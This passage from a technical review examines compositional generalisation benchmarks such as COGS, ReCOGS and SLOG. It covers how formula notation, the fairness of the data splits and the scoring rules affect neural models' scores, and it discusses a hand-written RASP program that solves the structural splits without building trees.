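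In the nesting splits, sentences with more nested clauses also have more words and longer formulas. The longest formula in Kim and Linzen's training data has 153 tokens, while the longest in the generalisation set has 480. A model may therefore fail on deeply nested sentences because it cannot handle long strings, whatever it has learned about nesting.

Wu and colleagues describe two ways a model could fail on long sentences. COGS numbers variables by position, so the answers for long sentences contain numbers that never occur in training. If the highest number in training is 47, the vector for the token `48` still has its random starting value. Their transformer also learns a vector for each position, and the vectors for positions that never occur in training are likewise still random.

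To separate length from depth, Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the variables in the combined formula. If the second sentence starts at position 20, for instance, the variable for "cake" changes from x_4 to x_24. The new examples are long and use high variable numbers, but no clause or modifier is nested more deeply than before. The team added between 256 and 3,072 of these examples to the training data.

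Accuracy on the nesting splits improved greatly for both the LSTM and the transformer, well past the best published results. This is strong evidence that the earlier near-zero scores did not show an inability to handle deeper nesting. Models that had seen at most two levels of nesting could interpret sentences with more, provided they had also seen long strings.

It is much less clear how much of this improvement is due to notation. The variable numbers are notation, since `48` could just as well have been `3` if no other variable had that number, but the positional embeddings are part of the model. Another possible cause of failure is that models learn when to stop writing, so a model that has never seen a formula longer than 153 tokens may end its answer too early.

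In 90.3% of the errors that Kim and Linzen recorded on nested sentences, the model had stopped too soon. The formula was correct except for its numbers in only 0.5%. This doesn't rule out trouble with new numbers, because a model that stops early may never reach the point where it needs one. But their transformer also got only 13% of the longest formulas right in the in-distribution test, where the nesting was familiar, so length was a serious problem by itself.

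T5, a pretrained transformer, encodes the distances between tokens instead of their absolute positions. After training on COGS, it still scored 0% on nested clauses and 9% on nested modifiers, so learned absolute positions are unlikely to be the only obstacle.

Joining examples removed all of these problems at once, so we can't tell from the result how much each one contributed. A better test of the notation would be to give ordinary short examples higher variable numbers without making them longer. If that alone raised the scores, it would show that the numbers had contributed to the failures. Notation could account for a small or large part of the gain.

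### Moving modifiers to the front

The split with modified subjects doesn't have this problem, because its test sentences are no longer than the training sentences. Wu and colleagues instead blame the failures there on how the variables are numbered and the order of the statements.

In training, a modified noun is always an object and so comes late in the sentence. In "Noah ate the cake on the plate", the cake is x_3, and it can never have a lower number than that. In "The cake in the tent burned", it is x_1:

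`*cake(x_1); *tent(x_4); cake.nmod.in(x_1, x_4) AND burn.theme(x_5, x_1)`

The statement about the modifier also comes right after the semicolon that ends the list of nouns with "the", which never happens in training. Wu and colleagues examined the errors of models trained on the original data and found no formula with a modifier statement in that position. The models had learned where modifiers appear in COGS training formulas and kept to those positions.

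They then changed the training data in several ways so that modifiers would occur with low numbers and in early positions.

Preposing moves a modified object to the front of the sentence, so "Emma was sold the box in the tent" becomes "The box in the tent Emma was sold". It was applied to 5% of the training examples that contained a prepositional phrase.

**Filler words** are one to three "um"s inserted at random places in the sentence. They don't change its meaning, but they shift the position numbers of the words that follow.

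**Participial phrases** are modifiers such as "painting the spaceship" in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". Wu and colleagues added them to subjects and objects in 15% of the training examples. In one version, the formulas mark these phrases with a new label, `acl`, while an easier version uses `nmod`, the label prepositional phrases already have.

The scores are for the original test sentences with modified subjects:

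| Training data | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Original COGS | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With preposing | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| With preposing and filler words | 20.5% | 8.7% |
| With participial phrases, new label | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| With participial phrases, `nmod` label | 82.7% | 88.7% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models failed on this split mostly because of how COGS names its variables. The experiments don't support such a strong claim, because all of these changes also alter the English sentences.

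With preposing, the formula for "The box in the tent Emma was sold" contains `box.nmod.in(x_1, x_4) AND sell.theme(x_7, x_1)`, which is almost the same as the formula for the burning cake. The sentences also start alike, with a modified noun followed by something other than an object. The box is not the subject, but a small network may not need that distinction. Preposing therefore provides low variable numbers and early positions, as intended, but also sentences that closely resemble the test sentences. The 20.5% is thus an upper limit on the share due to notation in these two conditions, and the true share is probably lower.

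Filler words would have been a cleaner test, but they add only two points to the effect of preposing, which is within the margin of error. This is not surprising, because an extra "um" can only push later words to higher numbers, and a modified subject needs a low number.

#### What participial phrases add

The largest gains, to 82.7% and 88.7%, have the least to do with notation. When a participial phrase has the label `nmod`, the word "painting" has exactly the same role in the formulas as "on" or "beside". The training data then contain subjects with what is in effect a prepositional phrase. This makes the split lexical, because the model only has to extend the pattern to three other prepositions.

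The version with the new label avoids this, because the model still never sees `nmod` on a subject. But it adds a new kind of modified noun phrase to the training data, and Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, suspected that this was what had helped. They reasoned that if the numbers and the order of the statements were the problem, participial phrases should help just as much when they occur only on subjects. After all, objects never lacked high numbers. So they removed the phrases from the objects and trained the transformer again:

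| Participial phrases on | New label | `nmod` label |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects and objects | 32.0% | 83.8% |
| Subjects only | 0.2% | 81.8% |

With the new label, almost the entire gain disappeared. One could object that these data still never show `nmod` with a low number, so the old association between prepositional phrases and high numbers remains. That is true, but it is equally true when the phrases occur on objects too, and there the transformer reached 32%. (The scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 18 points, but a fall to 0.2% is still hard to put down to chance.)

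Moisio and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call *type diversity*, the number of different ways the training data build a phrase of a given type. If plain nouns, nouns with participial phrases and nouns with prepositional phrases all occur as objects, and two of these also occur as subjects, the data give a model some evidence that all three are the same type of phrase. That evidence is much weaker if participial phrases occur only on subjects and prepositional phrases only on objects.

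They tested this by adding more kinds of noun phrase to COGS. They also used a notation for the formulas in which variables were no longer numbered by word position, and scoring that ignored the order of the statements. The new format raised the transformer's accuracy on modified subjects from 0.0% to only 2.1%. Participial phrases, adjectives and relative clauses together brought it to 55.4%, plural nouns to 69.3%, new verb tenses to 73.3%, and two kinds of artificial noun phrase to 92.4%. Adding more sentences of the old kinds had no effect.

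The 2.1% is the best available estimate of the effect of notation alone on this split, though it is imperfect. The new format also split words into smaller pieces and added labels for tense and number, and a transformer can still learn that modifiers occur late in a sequence even without position-based numbers. But the figure is hard to reconcile with the view that variable names were the main obstacle. The variety of the training sentences seems to have mattered far more.

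Notation can still affect structural generalisation. In one experiment on SLOG, an extension of COGS with more structural splits, Moisio and colleagues changed only the order of the statements in the formulas. For questions such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", the formula should contain a single question mark, in the place of the person who receives the jacket. In the original order, the model has to write the jacket's role before introducing the jacket, and it often put a question mark there too. It wrote more than one question mark in 63.2% of its answers. When the jacket was introduced first, this fell to 18.1%. On another split, the models had little success with the original order and none with the new one, so neither order is better on every split.

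### The same failures without variables

If notation were the whole problem, the failures should disappear once the answers no longer contain formulas. Yao and Koller (2022) tested this in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, before Wu, Manning and Potts ran their experiments. They gave T5 and BART, another pretrained transformer, the COGS sentences with two other kinds of answer, neither of which contains variables. One was the sentence's syntax tree, and the other was a list of word classes, such as "determiner, noun, verb".

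| Answer | Model | Modified subjects | Nested clauses | Nested modifiers | Lexical splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical form | BART | 0% | 0% | 12% | 91% |
| Logical form | T5 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 97% |
| Syntax tree | BART | 0% | 9% | 22% | 99% |
| Syntax tree | T5 | 5% | 7% | 9% | 99% |
| Word classes | BART | 0% | 6% | 19% | 98% |
| Word classes | T5 | 0% | 4% | 4% | 98% |

The word-class task is almost trivial. A program that gives every word its most frequent class in the training data scores at least 92% on each structural split. Yet in the sentence "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 labelled "on" as a verb. No training sentence has a preposition after the subject noun, and T5 evidently relied more on that pattern than on the word itself. In its logical form for the same sentence, T5 made the tray the theme of the screaming, as if it were a grammatical object.

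Yao and Koller attribute such errors to a tendency to reuse patterns from training. Wu and colleagues cite this work to support their bigram explanation, and the two accounts are compatible. If a decoder tends to produce familiar sequences of symbols, the notation matters because it determines which sequences are familiar. Deleting `x _` removes one misleading pattern. But a list of word classes has to follow the order of the English words, and changing the notation won't add sentences to the training data in which a preposition follows a subject noun.

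Probing results also suggest that the decoder is the weak point. Yao and Koller probed the output of BART's encoder for grammatical information. The probes recovered who did what to whom in 82% of the sentences with modified subjects and in more than 90% of the nested ones. With random vectors in place of BART's, accuracy on modified subjects was 25%. The encoder's output therefore contains much of the information that the decoder would need.

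However, these probes had trained on 60% of the generalisation set. When they trained only on the original training data, they scored 0% on modified subjects, just as the decoder had, which suggests that more than one kind of network has difficulty learning the right rule from these training sentences. BART still scored zero on modified subjects when it was given the correct syntax tree along with the sentence.

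Two parsers in Yao and Koller's results had no such difficulty. They first build a tree and then derive the formula from it according to the principle of compositionality. In the original COGS notation, the parsers scored 78% and 93% on modified subjects and almost 100% on both kinds of nesting. The task is therefore possible with this notation and training data, but they make it very hard for a model that has to learn from examples which symbol comes next.

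Yao and Koller also replaced the formulas with questions in plain English. Given "The cake on the table burned" and "What was burned?", the model had to answer "The cake on the table". T5 got 100% on modified subjects and at least 95% on both kinds of nesting. A crude rule such as copying everything before the verb would often give the right answer too, so these scores don't establish that the formulas had hidden an ability to handle these structures. In a harder version, the model had to use agreement to work out the structure. In "Noah ate the cake beside plates that was cooked", "was" shows that the cake, not the plates, was cooked. On two sets of such sentences, T5 scored 16% and 22%, and BART scored 37% and 14%, although the answers were ordinary English phrases.

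These results come from models from 2019 and 2020 and don't hold for all pretrained transformers. According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) found that pretrained language models handled modified subjects in COGS without difficulty. But the ordinary text used to pretrain such models contains many modified subjects, so the structure isn't new to them.

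## Equivalent answers and fair tests: ReCOGS and its critics

Two formulas have the same meaning if they are true in the same situations. Exact match in COGS is stricter and rejects answers that differ from the reference only in notation. Wu and colleagues therefore built ReCOGS, a revised version of COGS with a different notation, more training data and a scoring rule that compares meanings. ReCOGS addresses the marking of correct answers as wrong, but it doesn't settle whether the training data give a learner enough information to find the correct answers.

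### A notation that loses track of a zebra

Sameness of meaning is easy to get wrong, as an earlier revision of COGS shows. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, rewrote the formulas without variables. Their formula for "Camila gave a cake in a storage to Emma" is

`give(agent=Camila, theme=cake(nmod.in=storage), recipient=Emma)`

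Each participant is nested inside its event and each modifier inside its noun, so "the cake in the storage" looks the same in the formula whether it is a subject or an object. In COGS, its variable numbers and the position of the modifier statement would differ between the two cases.

Models do better on this format. T5 scored 89.8% on the generalisation set, compared with 83% in Yao and Koller's experiments with the original formulas. The training set-ups differed, so the format may not explain the whole gap. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites a similar comparison, in which accuracy rose from about 90% to over 95% on the lexical splits and from about 0% to 10% on the structural ones.

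Qiu and colleagues then raised T5's score to 99.5% with 100,000 extra training examples. They sampled these from a grammar that a program had extracted from the COGS training data, and they had removed the variables, which this kind of grammar can't handle. One of its rules combines two phrases and a preposition into a modified phrase. The grammar has only one category of phrase, so the result can go anywhere, including the subject position, and T5 could train on sentences with modified subjects. The 99.5% is good evidence that the grammar generalises, but not that T5 does so by itself.

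Wu and colleagues object that the new formulas don't always mean the same as the old ones. In COGS, the formula for "A zebra needed to walk" calls the zebra x_1 and makes it the agent of both events:

`need.agent(x_2, x_1)` and `walk.agent(x_4, x_1)`.

The zebra that has the need is therefore also the one that has to walk. The version without variables is

`need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`

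Here `xcomp` marks what is needed, the walking. Nothing connects the two mentions of a zebra, so the formula means that a zebra needs a zebra to walk. Suppose there are only two zebras, Ada and Bo. Ada needs Bo to walk, but neither zebra itself needs to walk. Then "a zebra needs a zebra to walk" is true and "a zebra needs to walk" is false, so the formulas differ in meaning.

Qiu and colleagues call their formulas "equivalent" to the originals and describe the conversion as "deterministic and reversible". It may well be reversible. If no COGS sentence describes one zebra needing another to walk, a program can safely treat two zebras in such a formula as one and restore the single variable. But the link between them then comes from the program, not the formula. A model that misread the sentence as being about two zebras would produce the same string and get full marks.

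For this reason, Wu and colleagues call the high scores on this format partly illusory.

But the problem arises only when one participant fills two roles and isn't referred to by name. "Emma needed to walk" avoids it because both mentions of Emma refer to the same person. In the sentence about Camila's cake, nobody fills two roles. Much of the gain on sentences without this problem probably comes from a notation that is easier to produce.

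The format would also fail on sentences such as "A zebra saw itself". Wu and colleagues note that logicians have long known variable-free notations that can express links like the one between "itself" and "a zebra", so the problem is specific to this format.

### Semantic exact match

ReCOGS keeps the variables and changes the scoring. Its measure, *semantic exact match*, works as follows:

1. Split the model's formula and the reference into individual statements, ignoring their order.
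2. Pair each variable in the model's formula with exactly one variable in the reference, leaving none over on either side.
3. Rename the model's variables accordingly and compare the two sets of statements. If they are identical, the answer is right. If not, try another pairing, and mark the answer wrong once every pairing has failed.

Take "Mia ate a cake", with the reference

`Mia(3); cake(21); eat(6) AND agent(6, 3) AND theme(6, 21)`

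and suppose that a model writes

`cake(5); Mia(9); eat(2) AND theme(2, 5) AND agent(2, 9)`.

Renaming 9 to 3, 5 to 21 and 2 to 6 produces the same statements as the reference, so the answer is right, even though it would have failed exact match.

Now suppose the model writes `agent(2, 5)` and `theme(2, 9)` instead. There are six ways to pair three variables with three others, but only the pairing above matches Mia, the cake and the eating correctly. That pairing turns `agent(2, 5)` into `agent(6, 21)`, which makes the cake the eater. The reference contains no such statement, so the answer is wrong.

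The pairing has to be one-to-one for the same reason that the zebra formula failed. `table(46) AND sturdy(7)` means that there is a table and that something is sturdy, while `table(1) AND sturdy(1)` means that the table is sturdy. If 46 and 7 could both become 1, the two formulas would match.

According to Wu and colleagues, in a language as simple as that of COGS, this procedure tests whether two formulas mean the same thing. It is slightly stricter than that. If a model added a redundant `cake(8)` to its correct answer, the formula would still be true in the same situations, because 8 and 5 could be the same cake, but it would be marked wrong for having four variables instead of three.

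The new measure accepts equivalent answers only during scoring. In training, a model still learns to reproduce one particular string, so the notation can affect what it learns.

### How ReCOGS differs from COGS

Wu and colleagues based most of the new dataset on their experiments with COGS. They kept the shorter variables, the joined examples, the preposing and the filler words. They also replaced the position numbers with random ones, used consistently within each formula, and made five versions of every example with different numbers. The five versions of each original example, plus 15,360 joined examples, increased the training set from 24,155 items to 135,547 after duplicates were removed. The generalisation set still has 21,000 items.

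Three further changes were not based on experiments. Names became statements like any other noun, so `Mia(4)` and `Mia(5)` can refer to two people called Mia. Names and nouns with "a" moved to the front of the formula, where nouns with "the" already stood. `eat.agent(6, 7)` became `eat(6) AND agent(6, 7)`, which separates the event from its roles.

ReCOGS changes so many things at once that we can't tell which change caused a difference between COGS and ReCOGS scores. A variant called ReCOGS_pos helps because it restores the position numbers and keeps the other changes. In *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, Bruns (2025) trained the same small transformer on this variant 20 times. The table compares his results with the transformer's original COGS scores.

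| Split | COGS, exact match | ReCOGS_pos, semantic exact match |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 splits | 81.3% | 88.6% |
| Modified subjects | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Nested clauses | 0.4% | 52.4% |
| Nested modifiers | 8.4% | 40.2% |

The 19.7% on modified subjects is very close to the 20.5% reached in COGS with preposing and filler words, so the rest of the revision seems to have contributed little to performance on that split.

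With random numbers, the transformer's score on modified subjects fell to 4.5%, while the LSTM scored 13.4%. Both models still scored almost 100% on the in-distribution test. Wu and colleagues conclude that position numbers had made parts of COGS artificially easy. This makes sense, because a model can work out a noun's number from the sentence if that number is the noun's position. With random numbers, it has to look back at its own output to find which number it gave to Mia.

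But the drop also counts against their explanation of the failures on modified subjects, which they attributed mostly to position numbers. If those numbers had been the main obstacle, removing them should have helped. Random numbers add a difficulty of their own, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it is consistent with the gain of only 2.1 points that Moisio and colleagues found with a notation without position numbers.

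It is also debatable whether keeping track of random numbers is part of understanding a sentence. Wu and colleagues treat it as part of variable binding, which they call one of the deepest challenges of interpreting language. But a person could understand "Mia ate a cake" perfectly and still find it tedious to remember that Mia is 3 and the cake is 21.

### Tuning the notation

A reviewer of the ReCOGS paper asked whether it might encourage "LF hacking", in which researchers keep reformatting the logical forms until scores go up. Wu and colleagues accept the risk but think such experiments can be productive for now. They argue that reformatting doesn't compromise the generalisation splits if the new formulas are true in the same situations as the old ones. Consistent improvements could then show which ways of writing meanings suit these models, and failures that persist in every notation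 would point to deeper limitations.

It would be unfair to accuse the authors of simply chasing higher scores, since their random numbers lowered them. But their reply depends on the formulas being equivalent, and the zebra example shows that careful researchers can be wrong about that. It also doesn't cover preposing or joined examples, which add new sentences to the training data. Even an equivalent notation can be a problem if researchers choose it because it raises scores on the generalisation set, as Csordás and colleagues did with their training settings. Researchers could reduce this risk by choosing a notation on some splits and reporting results on others.

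### When a split is fair

A test can compare meanings correctly and still be unfair. If two rules fit the training data but give different answers on the test, a learner that picks the unintended rule hasn't made a mistake in reasoning. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, call a split fair only if the training data are enough for an idealised learner to get every answer right.

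Their learner receives the tree structure of each input. During training, it also receives the correct value at every node of the tree, and it memorises what each operation outputs for each input to that operation. The split is fair if this is enough to master the task, which is guaranteed when training includes every operation with each of its possible inputs at least once.

Their small example from logic uses sentences of the form "if A, then B", written A ⇒ B. A is either true (T) or false (F). B is a truth value preceded by ¬, which reverses it, or by ε, which leaves it alone. There are eight such sentences, and four are enough for training:

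| Training sentence | After applying ¬ or ε | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | T ⇒ F | F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T ⇒ T | T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F ⇒ F | T |
| F ⇒ εT | F ⇒ T | T |

These rows show ¬ and ε with both truth values, and ⇒ with all four pairs. The learner can therefore evaluate T ⇒ ¬T, which it has never seen. The third row gives ¬T = F, and the first gives T ⇒ F = F. Without the third row, the learner wouldn't know what ¬ does to T, so testing it on T ⇒ ¬T would be unfair.

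A fair test can still be hard. Geiger and colleagues built a provably fair test of whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, and standard neural networks failed to generalise as required. Because the data were sufficient for that generalisation, the failures are evidence about the networks.

#### Modified subjects

Wu and colleagues doubt that the COGS split with modified subjects is fair. In training, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects. A learner could conclude that any noun can have such a modifier, or that only objects can. The second conclusion would be reasonable, since many languages treat subjects and objects differently, for instance in case marking.

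The formal definition doesn't settle whether the test is fair, because the answer depends on how the tree classifies phrases. If subjects and objects are the same type of phrase, the training data show how a noun combines with a modifier and how a noun phrase becomes a subject, and the learner only has to put these together. If they are separate types, the data never show what a modifier does in a subject.

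Yao and Koller's parsers did well on this split, so the data are sufficient for a system with suitable assumptions. The more varied noun phrases that Moisio and colleagues added probably led the transformer towards similar assumptions. A score of zero on the original split is therefore poor evidence that a network can't interpret modified subjects. The network may only have lacked the designers' assumptions about how to generalize from the data.

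#### The depth split in ReaSCAN

ReaSCAN (2021) contains a clearer case of unfairness. In this benchmark, a model reads a command and guides an agent around a grid of coloured shapes. One split tests deeper nesting. In *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) found that their transformer averaged 82.2% across the splits but scored only 27.3% on this one.

In the training commands, a target can have two conditions joined by "and", as in "the square that is in the same row as the box and in the same column as the circle". Both conditions apply to the square. The test commands replace "and" with "that is", so the box has to be in the same column as the circle. An English speaker knows this, but the training data never contain a second "that is", and everywhere else the phrase introduces a condition on the target, just as "and" does. Nothing in the data teaches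 a model trained from scratch to treat the two differently.

To check whether the model had adopted this unintended rule, Sikarwar and colleagues changed the second "that is" in each test command back to "and". The model gave the same answer as before 93% of the time and got 99% of the changed commands right. So it was following a consistent rule that fitted its training data, and the low score had little to do with depth.

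They then added the nested commands to the training data and tested the model on commands one level deeper, where it scored 85.6%. This is a different test, and the model had now seen some nesting, but it could evidently handle deeper nesting than it was trained on once the data made the meaning of "that is" clear.

### Tests that are easier than they look

Other flaws make scores too high. Kim and Linzen could exclude certain combinations from the COGS training data, such as "hedgehog" as an object, but a pretrained model's earlier training data probably included sentences about someone seeing a hedgehog.

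Kim, Linzen and Smolensky argued in 2022 that this uncontrolled exposure leads researchers to overestimate how well pretrained models generalise. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended their experiment by replacing the critical words with ones that did not occur in pretraining. Pretrained models' accuracy dropped drastically, while models trained from scratch did about as well as before.

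This supports the argument, though exposure may not explain the whole drop. Every word is new at first to a model trained from scratch, but a pretrained model already represents thousands of words well, and the unfamiliarity of an invented word could hurt its performance. Either way, a pretrained model's score on the original lexical splits can't be taken as a measure of generalisation from the COGS training data alone.

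#### New chains that compute old functions

Even without pretraining, a test item can be less new than it seems. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied chains of functions like those of Ramesh and colleagues. One function sorts the letters of a string, and another returns the most frequent letter. Applying them in either order gives the same result. If one order is in the training data and the other is in the test, the test chain doesn't appear in training, but the model has already learned the function it computes. Functions that return their input unchanged create many more such duplicates.

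Small transformers trained only on final answers depended heavily on these duplicates. With chains of random one-to-one substitutions, which have practically no duplicates, the models scored zero on new chains of two to six functions. When the researchers padded the same chains with do-nothing functions, the models scored almost perfectly. Models that also learned to write out the intermediate results did well in both cases.

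Pruthi and colleagues suggest that do-nothing functions partly explain why Ramesh and colleagues' models had some success when they gave only final answers. If they are right, success on chains absent from training does not necessarily show composition.

As with formulas, the result depends heavily on how "the same" is defined. Pruthi and colleagues ran each pair of chains on 1,000 strings and grouped chains that gave the same output at least 1% of the time. When no group appeared in both training and test, accuracy was 4%. When they required 95% agreement instead, many similar chains fell into different groups, and accuracy on the supposedly new functions was 84%.

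They also measured *module coverage*, which is how well the training data show each function in the places and contexts where the test uses it. For places, the measure is

D_pos = (1/k) Σ_j KL(P_test(T_j) ‖ P_train(T_j)),

where k here is the number of functions in a chain, T_j is the function in place j, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If every function is equally common in each place in training and test, D_pos is zero. Accuracy fell steadily as it rose, even for models that wrote out their intermediate results.

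The split with modified subjects resembles an extreme coverage gap, since the test puts modifiers where training never does. The comparison is loose, though, because Pruthi and colleagues used simple sequences and leave open how far their findings apply to hierarchical structures such as sentences.

### SLOG and pretrained language models

COGS has only three structural splits, so one questionable split matters a lot. SLOG, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds 17 more with 1,000 sentences each. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) describes SLOG as the current standard test of structural generalisation. Six of the added splits test deeper nesting, four move modifiers to new positions, six involve questions with words such as "who" and "what", and one changes which participant a relative clause leaves out.

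The same paper says that SLOG uses the COGS training set and that this set contains no relative clauses or such questions. That can't be quite right, because the paper gives the set's size as 32,755 examples, compared with 24,155 in COGS. It also describes tests that move relative clauses from objects to subjects, which presupposes that a model has seen them on objects. Whether the training set contains these constructions matters for fairness, because nobody could expect a model trained from scratch to interpret a construction it has never encountered in any form.

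*Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) further pretrained T5 to rearrange sentence structure before training it on SLOG. On clauses nested five or more deep in the middle of other clauses, two versions of this method beat ordinary T5 by 8 and 14 percentage points. These results use variable-free formulas, so they provide little evidence about whether the model can keep track of who fills two roles. The same limitation applies to the GPT-3 experiments by Drozdov and colleagues (2023), which used the variable-free version of COGS.

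Without further checks, a high score on any of these benchmarks could show that one of today's language models can translate the sentences into formulas, but not that it generalised from the training examples. Its pretraining text may contain the benchmarks themselves as well as the held-out words and structures, since COGS and ReCOGS are publicly available online.

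## What a high score shows: solving the task without sentence structure

Even on a fair test with no help from pretraining, getting structural splits right doesn't establish that a transformer represents sentences as trees. In a tree, "the cake on the table" is a single unit that can go wherever "the cake" can go. The COGS grammar builds such units recursively. One of its rules makes a noun phrase from a noun, a preposition and another noun phrase, which may itself contain a preposition.

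A high score shows that a model uses sentence structure only if no other method would work. Bruns wrote a program by hand for the positional variant of ReCOGS that gets almost every item right. The program builds no trees and uses only operations a transformer can carry out.

### Programs that a transformer could run

Bruns wrote it in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed as an abstract model of the transformer. A RASP program starts with two sequences, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on), and computes further sequences of the same length. Some operations treat each position separately, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do. To move information between positions, a program has to use `select` and then `aggregate`, which together correspond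 to attention. Two lines are enough to reverse a string:

`flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)`

`reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)`

For the input "hey", `length - indices - 1` is 2, 1, 0, which are the indices that positions 0, 1 and 2 should read from. `select` compares these numbers with the actual indices and records the matches, so position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself, and position 2 selects position 0. `aggregate` then fetches the selected tokens, giving "yeh". If a position selects several positions, `aggregate` averages their values. For example, if the values are 10, 20 and 30, a position that selects the first two gets 15.

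RASP leaves out anything a transformer can't do. For example, a RASP program can't repeat a step as many times as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A working RASP program is therefore good evidence that some transformer could perform the task, and *Tracr* (2023) compiles such programs into transformers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) adapts RASP to models that write their answers one token at a time, which can only look backwards.

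### A flat program for ReCOGS

Bruns's program translates a sentence in four steps:

1. A dictionary gives every word its possible classes, such as common noun, preposition or one of several types of verb. "Liked" can play four different verb roles, so the program keeps five parallel sequences of tags.
2. The program compares the tags with 19 fixed patterns. One is "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, noun phrase", as in "Ella sold a customer a car". Each pattern comes with a list of roles, in this case agent, recipient and theme.
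3. It assigns nouns to these roles, skipping any noun that belongs to a preposition.
4. It writes the next symbol of the formula, adds that symbol to its input and runs again.

Take "The cake on the table burned", where "cake" is word 1, "table" is word 4 and "burned" is word 5. The sentence matches the same pattern as "The flower grew", which has a single role, the theme. "Table" follows "on", so the program skips it and chooses the cake:

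`*cake(1); *table(4); burn(5) AND theme(5, 1) AND nmod.on(1, 4)`

The reference puts the `nmod` statement before the verb, but semantic exact match ignores the order.

The program never treats "the cake on the table" as a unit. It handles nesting through the loop in step 4. For "the ball in the bottle on the table", it goes through the prepositions from left to right and writes one statement for each, linking the noun before the preposition to the noun after it. Twelve nested modifiers take twelve rounds of the same rule. The program handles nested clauses similarly, one at a time.

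This is possible because nesting in COGS always extends to the right. Each new modifier or clause comes at the end of the previous one, so the program never has to return to something it left unfinished. "The cat that the dog chased slept" would be harder, because after the inner clause the program has to go back to "the cat" to find the subject of "slept". SLOG includes clauses nested in the middle of others, but Bruns did not write a program for it.

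Bruns chose the patterns by checking how much of the COGS grammar a set of sentences uses, ignoring differences in vocabulary. His 19 sentences use 92.3% of the grammar's expansions, and adding one with a prepositional phrase and one with a nested clause brings this to 100%. The first 21 sentences of the COGS training data reach only 71%. But this measure counts prepositional phrases as covered once they have appeared in any position, which assumes that subjects and objects are the same type of phrase. The split with modified subjects is debatable because of that same assumption, and Bruns warns that the measure is misleading here.

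The program scored 100% on the 3,000 in-distribution test sentences and on both nesting splits. On modified subjects it scored 92.2%, compared with 19.7% for the trained transformers. Bruns attributes the missing 7.8 points to a mistake he made while working in a hurry. He later wrote a second program for the original COGS formulas, and it is also nearly perfect on the structural splits under exact match.

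A perfect score on these splits doesn't show that a model represents sentences as trees. It doesn't rule out trees either, since Yao and Koller's parsers, which build them, also did well.

### What happens without the skipping rule

Bruns says he added the skipping rule to handle training sentences, before it turned out to be useful for modified subjects. In a training sentence like "A horse gave the cake beside a table to the mouse", the rule keeps the program from mistaking the table for the recipient.

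Without this rule, a flat method that picked the nearest noun before the verb would treat the table as the thing that burned in "The cake on the table burned", and write `theme(5, 4)` instead of `theme(5, 1)`. Bruns calls this an *attraction error*, after a mistake people make in speech when a verb agrees with the nearest noun, as in "the price of the tickets are high". Small transformers trained only on COGS sentences can't have learned the error from human examples, because those sentences are all grammatical.

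To test the prediction, he trained ten transformers from scratch and examined their errors on modified subjects. He limited the analysis to sentences with one verb and an agent to its left, and to answers with exactly one wrong statement. In 765 of the 767 such errors, the wrong statement was the one that named the agent. In 740 of those 765, the model had chosen the noun nearest the verb. Given "The baby beside a valve painted the cake", for example, a model wrote that the valve did the painting.

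When a sentence has only one prepositional phrase, the nearest noun is also the only other noun before the verb, so most of these errors don't show that distance matters. Sentences with two phrases are more informative because they offer two wrong choices, such as the stool and the table in "A girl on the stool on the table drew a frog". In all 22 errors of this kind, the model chose the noun nearer the verb. This fits the hypothesis, but the sample is small.

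The training data may explain the habit. No subject in the original COGS training data has a modifier, so the nearest noun before a verb is always its subject. This is also true of the sentences that Wu and colleagues added by preposing, such as "The box in the tent Emma was sold", where the subject "Emma" is right before the verb. A model that learned to pick the nearest noun would therefore make no mistakes in training.

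#### How well the prediction fits the program

The prediction follows less directly from the program than Bruns's description suggests. He describes attraction errors as what the program would produce without the skipping rule, but the simplified code in his appendix numbers the nouns from left to right and gives the first role to the first noun. Without the skipping rule, this code would still handle "The cake on the table burned" correctly. In the sentence about the baby, it would still make the baby the agent but would wrongly make the valve the thing painted.

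The trained transformers made a different error, so they do not behave like this code with one rule missing. They behave more like a flat method that searches outwards from the verb. The prediction was still specific and could easily have failed, but its success supports flat methods of that kind rather than Bruns's program in particular.

The analysis also covers only a small part of the failures. If these ten models scored about as badly as the other transformers, they must have given around 8,000 wrong answers on this split, and the 767 errors are roughly a tenth of that. Bruns says that answers with several errors are common and that he hasn't explained them. The analysis leaves out sentences like the one about the burning cake too, because the cake is a theme and not an agent.

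#### A second hard split

By the same reasoning, models should do badly wherever a modifier separates a verb from one of its nouns, or two of its nouns from each other. The training data contain sentences such as "Liam gave the monkey a chalk in the container". Bruns moved the modifier to the recipient in 328 of them, as in "Liam gave the monkey in the container a chalk". Ten transformers trained on the usual data averaged 13% on these, no better than on modified subjects, though the results varied widely between runs. Bruns learned afterwards that SLOG already had a split of this type and that models did poorly on it.

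The failure is useful evidence because the recipient isn't a subject, so an explanation based only on how the training data treat subjects would not have predicted it. But it doesn't specifically favour flat methods. The training data never show a modified recipient in this position, so Wu and colleagues' account, in which models keep to familiar positions, would also predict a low score.

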